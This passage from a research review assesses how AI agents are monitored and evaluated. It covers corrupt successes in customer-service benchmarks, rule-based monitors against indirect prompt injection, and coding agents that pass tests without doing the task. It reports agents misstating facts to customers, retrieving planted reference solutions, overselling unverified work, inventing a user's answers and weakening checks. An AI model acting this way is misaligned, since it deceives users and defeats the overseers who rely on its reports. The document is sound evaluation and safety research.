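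At least 46 of the 48 runs broke the formatting rule against combining text with a tool call. Claude broke this rule in 128 of its 140 runs, so even if the 12 other runs were all among the 58 with perfect scores, the remaining 46 perfect-score runs must have broken it. Some of the 48 may also have had more serious faults, but the paper doesn't report how many broke any other rule, and the 83% doesn't show this either.

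In seven instances, o4-mini acted on an account without first verifying the customer's identity. In 11 instances, Claude did arithmetic in its message instead of calling the required calculator. An automaton that checks the order of actions could easily catch the first violation. To catch the second, it would also need a proposition that is true when a message contains a calculation.

AgentPex also counted 30 cases in which Claude didn't check the records again after changing them. Checking again is a sensible precaution, but in the paper's main example this requirement comes from a plan that the language model predicted for the task. A judge model can thus add requirements that nobody wrote down and that the operator may not agree with.

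GPT-5 mini both extracted the rules and judged the runs, each only once. Sharma and colleagues checked a small sample from the telecom domain by hand. None of the 13 flagged violations was a false alarm, but a sample this small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. They also checked one rule from each of ten extracted specifications. The agent's instructions fully supported nine of these rules, and the tenth lacked a condition that limits when it applies. AgentPex took 139 seconds and about nine model calls per run and cost about two cents, which is acceptable for grading but too slow for blocking actions live.

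Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, give stronger evidence that outcome scores miss important faults. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, accepts a successful run only if it also meets six criteria:

- The agent's actions follow the policy.
- Its statements about the policy are correct.
- Its statements about data match what the tools returned.
- It does what it claims to do.
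- It respects the customer's stated wishes.
- It answers the customer's questions.

They call a run that reaches the correct end state but fails a criterion a *corrupt success*. They tested three agents on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, with four attempts per task:

| Agent | Retail success, before → after | Corrupt share | Airline success, before → after | Corrupt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
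| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 27% | 60% → 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 56% | 48% → 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 76% | 40% → 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on outcomes but lower after the six checks were applied. No agent got through all four attempts without a violation on more than 24% of the tasks.

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, so its judgments could have been biased towards its own runs. Cao and colleagues examined all 131 airline runs that it had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 94% to 95% of each agent's. They also confirmed 89% of a separate random sample of 150 flagged errors. This is good evidence that most of the flagged violations were real. But both checks covered only errors that the judge had reported, so they can't show how many it missed or whether it missed more in its own runs.

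The six criteria also treat all violations alike. In one flagged run, Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning that a cabin upgrade is possible. In another, Mistral-Large-3 charged a customer three times the agreed price. Both count as corrupt successes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk.

Some of the fault lies with the benchmark. In one run, GPT-5 refused a series of forbidden requests and then offered to book a new flight, which the policy allowed. The simulated customer agreed, but its message also contained the signal that ends the session, so the agent couldn't make the booking. The run received full marks because the database hadn't changed, and would have received none if the agent had made the booking. An outcome score can therefore penalize good service as well as miss bad service,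 because its designers also have to foresee what an agent may do.

### False statements after the right calls

A monitor that reads only tool calls would miss many of these corrupt successes, because the fault was in what the agent said. In each of these runs, the database ended in the correct state:

| Agent and action | Statement | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 looked up a customer and transferred her to a human agent | She is a Gold member | Her profile says "regular" |
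| Kimi-K2-Thinking moved a passenger to the correct flights | The second flight leaves at 5 p.m. | It leaves at 11 p.m. |
| Mistral-Large-3 upgraded a ticket after the customer agreed | The upgrade costs $69 | The customer paid $209 |
| Mistral-Large-3 discussed changes to a booking | Gold members get one free bag | They get three or four, depending on the cabin |

In the first run, the agent opened the customer's profile before the transfer, as a rule about order would require. It then repeated her false claim in its summary for the human agent, who might have offered her compensation reserved for Gold members. A monitor would give the same result for this run and one with a truthful summary unless one of its propositions compares the summary with the profile.

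Cao and colleagues' counts for the airline runs give a rough idea of how common such faults are. Across the three agents, their breakdown lists 178 errors in the flagged runs:

| Kind of error | Count | What a monitor would need |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about policy or data | 95 | The meaning of the message and a source to compare it with |
| Action or decision against the policy | 50 | Tool calls, often with facts about the booking |
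| Claim that doesn't match the agent's actions | 22 | Tool calls and the meaning of the message |
| Customer's wish or question ignored | 11 | The meaning of the conversation |

More than half of the errors were false statements about policy or data. This share would probably be lower among all runs, because the outcome score had already removed many runs with wrong actions. An operator who relies on outcome scores would also discard those runs, so false statements are the largest problem among the runs the operator would accept. A monitor that checks only the order of calls can't detect false statements directly.

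A rule about the order of actions can flag some unsupported statements without checking whether they are correct. Mistral-Large-3 quoted the $69 without having looked up any economy fares, and in another run it invented a flight without searching for one. The rule "never quote a fare before a search" would flag both runs, provided that a proposition recognizes a quoted fare. It would not flag the 5 p.m. departure, because the agent had searched for flights and then misreported the result.

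Rules can also handle consent. Twice, Kimi-K2-Thinking tried to use a travel certificate that the customer had chosen, received an error, and switched to a gift card without asking again. A designer could treat a change of payment method like an edit in the release automaton, so that it cancels the earlier confirmation. The monitor would then block the gift card payment until the customer agreed to it, but it would need a reliable way to recognize agreement in free text.

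With a few more propositions, a monitor could therefore catch some false statements. If a departure time comes from a tool, a program can extract the times from the agent's message and compare them with the tool's output. Misstatements of policy are harder to catch, because the agent can phrase them in many ways and a half-truth may mislead as much as a falsehood. The labelling function for these would probably have to be a judge model. The automaton could still combine the judge's answers with other events, but the verdict would take more computation and be only as reliable as the judge.

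### Automata learned from recorded runs

Because people may leave out requirements when they write rules, another approach is to learn the automaton from agents' behaviour. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, did this for twelve public collections of runs, including τ²-bench. They label each message with an activity, usually the name of the tool that the agent called. The automaton has a start state and one state for each activity, and it can move from one activity to another if the second followed the first in the recorded runs. They drop most transitions that occurred only once. The automata for τ²-bench are small, with 18 states for airline, 19 for retail and 43 for telecom.

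Cho and colleagues use these automata to predict the next step, estimating each activity's probability from how often it follows the current state. A language model given the automaton's state as context predicted the next step better than it did with a competing method on all eight collections where they could compare the two methods.

The probabilities also help predict failure. A step with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p. If agents write to the customer after 80% of order look-ups and pay a refund after 1%, the message has a surprise of 0.3 and the refund 6.6. In many tasks, runs with a high average surprise fail more often. The best predictor using features of this kind scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every failing run ranks as riskier than every successful one.

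*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) similarly learns Markov chains from agents' runs to explain the agents' strategies. In both cases, the learned model describes what agents usually do, which may differ from what an operator requires. Cho and colleagues include failed runs in their data, and every state of their automata is an accepting state. On τ²-bench, a single automaton could replay the runs of four language models without meeting a forbidden step. But agents on this benchmark often break its policy, so the automaton can also replay a run that violates a rule without meeting a forbidden step.

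These automata are also limited because each state represents only the latest activity. Suppose that in most recorded sessions a supervisor approves a refund, the agent looks up the order, and then the agent pays the refund. The learned automaton will permit a refund after any look-up, even without approval, because it is in the same state just before the payment in both cases. The hand-written refund automaton needs only three states to separate these cases, because its designer knew which event to track.

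Learning only from successful runs would be of limited help, because runs selected by an outcome score would include corrupt successes, which made up 27% to 78% of the successes in Cao and colleagues' tests. If successful agents often skip a confirmation, the automaton would learn that skipping it is normal. An agent that handles a rare complaint correctly may also look suspicious, because few recorded agents faced one.

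A learned automaton can still help the people who write the rules. It could show, for example, that telecom agents often change a setting without first looking up the customer's data usage. Someone who knows the business can then decide whether to forbid this, allow it or ask why the agents do it.

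## Security records of tool-using agents: structure against content

Rules against attacks are harder to write in advance than a company's refund procedure, because the attacker chooses the method and may need only ordinary tool calls. In an *indirect prompt injection*, for example, an attacker plants an instruction in an email or a web page, and an agent that reads the text follows it. If the instruction is to make a bank transfer, that transfer looks like any other in the log.

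In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos and colleagues tested how far a few general rules go against such attacks. They didn't run any agents, but replayed runs from three benchmarks through a monitor:

- **AgentDojo** plants injections in the data of agents that do banking, travel, chat and office tasks. The main analysis covers runs by GPT-4o without defences.
- **STAC** contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one and end in a harmful step.
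- **R-Judge** contains 571 short records, each with a human label of "safe" or "unsafe".

### Five rules about approval

Each of the five rules requires an approval before a certain kind of risky action:

| Kind of action | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destruction | delete, cancel, purge |
| Removal of protection | disable, unlock |
| Payment | transfer, pay, schedule a payment |
| Export | send, share, upload |
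| Control | adjust a device, change a setting |

The first rule requires every destructive action to have been approved at some earlier step (⧫): □∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫approved(a)). The monitor recognizes destructive actions and approvals by keywords in tool names. In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls "confirm_for_deletion" and then calls "delete". The monitor counts the "confirm_for_deletion" call as an approval and raises no alarm, although every STAC chain is an attack.

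The ∀ makes this a first-order rule, like the earlier rule about ticket numbers. Such a rule can tie an approval to a particular payee p and amount m, which an automaton with only the propositions *approved* and *transfer* can't do:

□∀p ∀m (transfer(p, m) → ⧫approved(p, m)).

The logic can also express time limits. One rule allowed an export only within 24 hours of the user's consent. On logs the researchers wrote themselves, the monitor accepted an export after 12 hours and flagged one after 48.

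The five general rules used none of this precision. The monitor kept only the kind of action and the run it belonged to, with these results:

| Runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

Programming errors probably don't explain the misses in STAC. Four monitors, one of them with a machine-checked algorithm, all flagged 347 chains. Nearly all of the other 136 end in an action outside the five kinds, such as a change to a spam filter or a calendar.

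The last row is the *benign firing rate*, the share of harmless runs with an alarm. It is 29.3%, which Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge is too high for blocking actions live, though the rules can still help people choose which runs to review. An alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, which might leave time to intervene. But some of these early alarms may have concerned a payment or an email that the user wanted.

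### Rules about history, records without it

The rules depend on earlier approvals, but the records contain almost none. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC chains and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. If *approved* is never true, the rule "no deletion without an earlier approval" becomes "no deletion". A list of forbidden verbs would then give the same verdicts without temporal logic.

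In AgentDojo's banking domain, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because customers ask a banking agent to move money. In the travel domain, where agents rarely pay or send anything, the rules flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

Better extraction can't recover the approvals in AgentDojo, because each run has only one user message, which states the task. The user never gets a turn to approve a proposed action. In a harmless run, that first message may authorize the payment, but the rule doesn't count it as approval.

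Not all agent records have this shortage. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the agent must ask for confirmation before it changes anything. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs, the customer gives permission before the first change. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so these runs can't show how well the rules would detect one. None of the three security benchmarks records real times, so the researchers had to write their own logs for the 24-hour rule.

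### What one more recorded fact buys

A rule that checks only the types and order of an agent's actions can't separate the following two banking runs. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the agent sends the money to an account that the look-up lists as a past recipient. In the second, a planted email asks for a payment, and the agent sends the money to an account number that appears only in that email.

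The payee rule uses one more fact, namely whether earlier account data listed the recipient:

□∀p (transfer(p) → ⧫known_payee(p)).

For GPT-4o's banking runs, Kekatos and colleagues compared this rule with the general payment rule on its own:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44% (11 of 25) |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24% (6 of 25) |

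The extra fact removes almost half of the false alarms but lowers detection by about nine points. It can't help when an attacker sends money to an existing payee, and a customer's first payment to a new plumber still raises a false alarm.

Twenty-five harmless runs are too few to measure the benefit well. The same comparison across 22 models gave a median drop in false alarms of 8 points, well below GPT-4o's 20. The payee rule can only remove alarms that the general rule raises, so the direction of the change was certain beforehand, and the size of the drop is more useful than the very small p-value reported for it.

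To make more such rules possible, Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every step: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, the state before and after, and the trust domain of the content. With the approval field, a monitor could check who approved which payment. With the two states, it could check whether a call unlocked a door or the door was already unlocked. The software that runs the agent has all these facts when it calls a tool, so recording them takes little extra work. But the approval field will stay empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything.

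The same limit affects rules for coding agents. In *TellOnce* (2026), 19 of 31 correctly specified rules could not be judged reliably from the event the monitor observed. A monitor's verdict also cannot be more trustworthy than the record it is based on.

### Two rule sets on R-Judge

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) collects records of agents that work with software, websites, money and smart homes. The records are short, averaging 2.6 turns. Trained annotators labelled each one safe or unsafe and described the risk. The safe records also come from situations in which the agent could have done harm, so recognizing a dangerous situation isn't enough to get the label right. The researchers made some of these safe records by replacing the risky action in an unsafe record with a safe one.

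Kekatos and colleagues applied their five rules to the 571 records in the public release, 301 of them unsafe and 270 safe. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent, the contract system from the customer-service experiments, on the same records:

| Measure | Five general rules | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe records flagged (recall) | 23.6% | 87.0% |
| Safe records flagged | 16.3% | about 3% |
| Flagged records that are unsafe (precision) | 62% | 97.0% |

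The 62% and the 3% follow from the other published figures. Since 53% of the records are unsafe, an alarm from the general rules is little more informative than a coin toss, while an alarm from ContrAgent is nearly always correct.

Kekatos and colleagues attribute their low score to the records, arguing that most of the unsafe ones are harmful only in what the text means, so no monitor that checks structure, including other rule-based checkers, would do better on R-Judge. But ContrAgent did far better without a judge model, using automata, which are less expressive than first-order logic. The low score was therefore due mostly to the five rules rather than to structural checking in general.

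R-Judge's make-up helps explain the gap. Of the 569 records in the original version, 414 come from a collection of prompt injections, and judging by the scores Yuan and colleagues report for each group, these include 200 of the 300 unsafe records. In one example, a search of the user's notes returns a planted instruction to give "my friend Amy" permanent access to the front door. *AgentAuditor* (2025) also criticizes R-Judge for mixing security cases with safety cases.

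Injections have a recognizable structure, in which the agent reads outside text and then acts on it. After such a read, one ContrAgent contract requires a new confirmation before the agent sends anything, and Xiao and colleagues credit this contract for their R-Judge result. The five general rules depend on the verbs in tool names, regardless of where an instruction came from. In another unsafe record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. None of the five rules flags this, and the keyword list even counts "grant" as a sign of approval. Kekatos and colleagues caught the case with a rule that requires consent for permanent access, but they wrote the rule after seeing the record.

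### Foresight or fitting

The two teams also based their rules on different information. Kekatos and colleagues chose ordinary English verbs for each kind of action before they measured any results. They later corrected two matching errors, which didn't affect R-Judge. Xiao and colleagues derived their contracts from the benchmark's own list of risk types and applied seven to each record. They don't report holding back any R-Judge records for testing.

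The ten risk types, such as "privacy leakage", "financial loss" and "physical health", are of little help to a rule-writer because they describe harms rather than events that a monitor could check. When Yuan and colleagues added the list to GPT-4o's instructions, the share of unsafe records the model flagged rose from 85% to 90%, but the share of safe records it flagged also rose, from 48% to 70%. A rule-writer could turn "financial loss" into many different conditions on tool calls, and any knowledge of the records makes it easier to choose among them.

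A recall of 87.0% means the contracts caught about 262 unsafe records. Even if those included all 200 injections, the contracts must also have caught about 60 of the other 100 records, which involve many kinds of accident. They did so with only about eight false alarms. This result is surprisingly good for seven contracts, and it is the one that most needs testing on new records.

AgentDojo gives a clearer view of what prior knowledge is worth, because Xiao and colleagues tried two sets of contracts there. The first set blocks an action if its target came from a tool's output and isn't among the task's legitimate targets. Its designers used no knowledge of the attacks. The second set comes from the recorded attacks themselves. The table adds the five general rules for comparison:

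| Rules | What the writers drew on | Successful attacks stopped or flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | Kinds of risky action | 70% | 29.3% |
| ContrAgent, first set | Legitimate targets of each task | 71% | 0.8% |
| ContrAgent, second set | The attacks | 91% | 0.3% |

The first row covers GPT-4o, while the other two combine 22 models. The teams also measured false alarms differently, so small differences between their results are not meaningful. Across the 22 models, attack success fell from 18.0% to 5.3% with the first set of rules and to 1.7% with the second. Xiao and colleagues treat the 1.7% only as a diagnostic, because they learned the second set from the same attacks they tested it on, which let it stop most of those the first set had missed. The R-Judge result deserves similar caution, although a list of risk types reveals much less than recorded attacks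 do.

The first set also has a limitation, because its low false-alarm rate depends on the reference solution that the benchmark supplies for each task. The contracts take some of the legitimate targets from that solution, and a bank that deploys an agent has no reference solutions for future requests.

Still, fitting to the records doesn't explain the whole gap on R-Judge. Security engineers distrusted outside input long before R-Judge, so a careful designer could have written the confirmation rule without seeing the records. What a designer could achieve in advance probably lies between 23.6%, which partly reflects five crude rules, and 87.0%. Running the seven contracts unchanged on other records would narrow this range. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) compares judge models on R-Judge and three other suitable collections, the largest with 3,615 records. It uses 564 R-Judge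 records with revised labels, so a few of the original labels may be open to dispute, but far too few to explain a gap of 63 points.

### Harm in the meaning of text

Both teams say that what remains is harm in the meaning of text, but they disagree about how much there is. Kekatos and colleagues put it at about 29% of STAC cases and most of the unsafe R-Judge records. Xiao and colleagues describe the R-Judge records that they missed, about 39 of 301, as "semantic rather than procedural". The estimates differ partly because the line between structure and content moves when someone thinks of a new proposition. Three unsafe cases from R-Judge show this:

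| What the agent did | What a monitor would need |
|---|---|
| Posted a file link that lets readers edit, not just comment | The value of one argument |
| Switched off all electrical devices when the user left home, including the security cameras | A list of devices that must stay on |
| Posted unverified information about a classmate at the user's request | The meaning of the post and its effect on the classmate |

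The first two harms are visible in a record's structure once a designer has thought of them. In the third, the tool, the approval and the recipient can all be in order, and none of the twelve proposed fields would distinguish this post from a harmless one.

Of the AgentDojo attacks that the first set of ContrAgent contracts missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. The planted text distracted the agent from its task or changed what it told the user. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call with legitimate values.

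A judge model can read the text, but it makes other mistakes. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 58% of the safe records in the injection group but only 11% in the other group, where it also caught 72% of the unsafe records. That suggests using rules for injections and a judge for accidents, although GPT-4o is an old model and newer judges do better. AgentAuditor, which gives a judge model similar past cases to consult, scored higher on R-Judge than ContrAgent. GPT-4o misjudged both the editable link, which a rule about link permissions would have caught, and the post about the classmate.

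## Coding agents: passing checks and failing review

Coding agents usually work behind a stronger gate than other agents, because a computer can run a program and compare the results with the right answers. This checks part of what the program does, whereas a monitor that reads tool calls can't judge what a post says about a classmate.

The usual gate resembles the release automaton without its reviewer. Any edit moves it to the state *edited*. A successful build, which turns the source code into a runnable program, then moves it to *built*, and passing the tests moves it from *built* to *passed*. The agent may submit its work only when the gate is in *passed*.

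Nearly all of the gate's strength comes from the proposition *tests pass*, which combines many small checks. In the simplest case, each test runs the agent's program f on an input xᵢ and compares the output with an expected answer yᵢ:

tests pass = (f(x₁) = y₁) ∧ (f(x₂) = y₂) ∧ … ∧ (f(xₙ) = yₙ).

METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, used a task of this kind, in which the agent had to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji. In one of the 26 tests, the input is "hello" with the positions 0 and 3, and the correct output is "hel". In another, the input contains emojis of a flower, a pizza and a pointing hand, and the correct output is the pizza alone. These tests can reject an agent that took every step in the right order but cut the text in the wrong place. However, two programs that give the same results in all 26 tests get the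 same label, even if one is undocumented and so tangled that nobody else can maintain it.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. For each one, an agent must write a *patch* (a change to the code) that solves the problem. Two sets of tests check the patch. As OpenAI explained when it introduced the benchmark in 2024, tests in the first set fail before the fix and must pass after it, while tests in the second set already pass and must continue to pass. The first set checks whether the problem is solved and the second checks whether anything else broke, but only for behaviour that somebody wrote a test for.

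### Patches that passed and then went to review

METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed every test. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could have accepted without further work.

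| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The reviewers estimated that the passing attempts needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a developer had spent on the whole task. This figure is rough because there were only four such attempts and the reviewers hadn't written the original patches. Both projects also have higher standards than many companies set for their internal code.

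In a larger study by METR (2026), four *maintainers*, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them again.

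To allow for this noise, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

The adjustment may make the models' scores too high. Suppose a share p of a model's patches deserve acceptance, and maintainers accept 68% of those and a share f of the rest. They then accept 0.68p + f(1 − p) of all patches, and dividing this by 0.68, as the adjustment does, gives more than p unless f is zero. If f is 10%, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% has a p of 41%, but its adjusted score is 50%. However, if some maintainers recognized the old human patches, the 68% is too high, which would make the adjusted scores too low.

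Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which no test covered. Others broke neighbouring code or didn't solve the reported problem, although the two sets of tests are meant to catch these faults. A patch can pass every test in the second set and still break code that none of them runs.

Two differences between the studies may partly explain why the 2026 result looks much better than the earlier one, in which no patch was acceptable. In 2026, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault that all four passing attempts had in 2025. The patches were also far smaller, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. In both studies, the agents could not revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human developer normally would, so the results describe first submissions, not the best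 the agents could do.

### Tests that reject correct code

An operator who adds more tests can also add requirements that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. A second-hand summary, Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is contaminated by broken tests*, gives the main causes: in 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests relied on a function name that the task description didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked unrelated features.

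METR found far fewer such errors. The maintainers in its study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and judged that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of these problems. The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI chose tasks that strong models kept failing, and faulty tests account for a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. Suppose 80 of the 500 tasks have faulty tests that no honest solution passes. A model that solves half of the other 420 fails 290 tasks, 28% of them because of faulty tests. A model that solves 95% of the 420 fails only 101 tasks, 79% of them because of faulty tests.

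OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and said some tasks are too strict, vague or misleading because they come from real projects. In a real project, a developer who doesn't know what to call a function can ask a colleague.

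Faulty tests do more damage when they determine an agent's reward than when they only grade its work. An agent that fixes the bug but picks its own function name gets no reward, while one that remembers the project's published fix gets the full reward. Whale Alert reports that the first audit found several models reproducing published fixes exactly.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also pass by finding the answer instead of working it out. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if the solution doesn't reflect the ability the task was meant to test. An unearned pass counts as a *violation* only if the run also shows a concrete way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. An unearned pass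 without this evidence may only mean the tests were too weak.

A program first searches each run for suspicious actions. A judge model then classifies the run, and a second judge tries to overturn the verdict. If the two disagree, another model decides. The most common violation was to retrieve the reference solution, which the benchmark had unintentionally left within the agent's reach. On SWE-bench Pro, the shares of tasks with at least one violation were:

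| Model | Tasks with a violation | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 104 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 |

The rates rose steeply and then fell sharply in the newest models. Excluding failed tasks from the comparison explains little of the fall, although a model that gives up a shortcut may fail the task. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 still had violations on 24, or 67%. Luo and colleagues didn't equalize the models' access to the network or to old versions of the code, so we can't tell from the table how much of each change came from the model itself. The opportunity to take shortcuts clearly matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 13% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

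There is limited evidence that the judges are accurate. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 87% of them. Because most runs fell into the same class, their agreement statistic implies that chance alone would produce 83% agreement. The judges matched the researchers on all 31 runs that both people labelled the same way under the full three-way classification. Those are presumably the clearest cases, and a perfect score on 31 is still compatible with an error rate of about 11%.

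*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured shortcuts on multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis, program speed and file reconstruction. Every task had an honest solution. The detector, itself a rule-based monitor, checked the log of commands and file accesses for signs that the agent had skipped required steps, used leaked answers or altered the measurement.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
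|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, but V3 then learned mainly from example answers and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. R1-Zero took shortcuts more often, which fits the idea that rewarding agents for passing checks teaches them to take shortcuts. However, the models' later training also differed in other ways, and Thaman calls the comparison observational. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5, which Thaman classes as a model trained with reinforcement learning as part of a broader process, took none on the standard tasks.

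Some of the detailed figures are hard to reconcile with the stated sample. Each model ran ten six-step instances of each kind of task, so a single flagged step would be 1.7%, yet the reported rates for V3 within each kind are between 0.4% and 0.8%. The gap between the sibling models is large enough to remain even if the figures are quite imprecise. Thaman also checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed shortcuts, but a sample of 50 can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 7%, which is as large as the overall rate of detected shortcuts (6.5%).

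Another way to avoid relying on a judge is to plant the shortcut. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put a folder with the reference solution and the tests into each of 89 command-line tasks and recorded every access to it. They varied how much the instructions revealed:

| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
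|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because an operator can forbid cheating in general but can't name a weakness that nobody has found yet. For four of the five models, the general warning roughly halved the rate, and the specific warnings almost eliminated the behaviour.

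The first column is harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder marks it as off limits, but the note they reproduce only describes the contents, so an agent that opens the folder hasn't necessarily broken a rule. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The recorded proposition is "opened the file", but the requirement is closer to "solved the task independently and didn't hide any help". The record also can't show shortcuts the researchers didn't plant, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound on all cheating.

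How often a model cheats depends on the benchmark. Four of the models took shortcuts on 78% to 100% of the tasks in a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, but on at most 2% of the tasks in another benchmark. GLM-5.2 used the planted folder more than the other three but took the fewest shortcuts when the tests contradicted the instructions.

### Overstated completion

All of these results come from tests that researchers set up. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. It looked for *overselling*, in which the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work is more complete or better verified than the evidence shows. It also looked for *monitor evasion*, in which the agent weakens a check on its work without permission.

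| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe cases | Transluce's own sessions, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

In one severe case, an agent had to ask the user sixteen questions about a plan, but a broken tool returned every reply blank. The agent invented the answers, recorded them as the user's decisions and saved the file. In a milder case, the agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen the link.

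Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions by collecting each claim about the state of the work and searching the session for evidence, such as a test run and its output. Transluce refined the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, compared the results with a small set of human labels, and had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe verdict. Transluce doesn't report how often the judge agreed with the human labels.

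The severe rates are more trustworthy than the totals because the second model never challenged the milder verdicts. The rules are also strict, counting a false claim even if the agent corrects it three messages later. Almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion came from a single user whose projects had unusually explicit review rules. Many other sessions had no check to evade, so 1.9% may understate how often agents evade a check when there is one.

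When an agent oversells its work, the effect on a gate depends on where the labelling function gets *tests pass*. If the label comes from the software that ran the tests, a false claim leaves the automaton's state unchanged. If it comes from the agent's report, a false claim opens the gate. Either way, the claim can mislead a reviewer who trusts the agent's summary.

### Displaced effort or a standing fault

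Agents may neglect documentation because training on tests shifted their effort away from it, as the multitask model predicts, or they may have been poor at it all along. The clearest way to find out would be to measure the same model's unchecked work before and after training on tests. None of these studies did this, but some offer indirect evidence.

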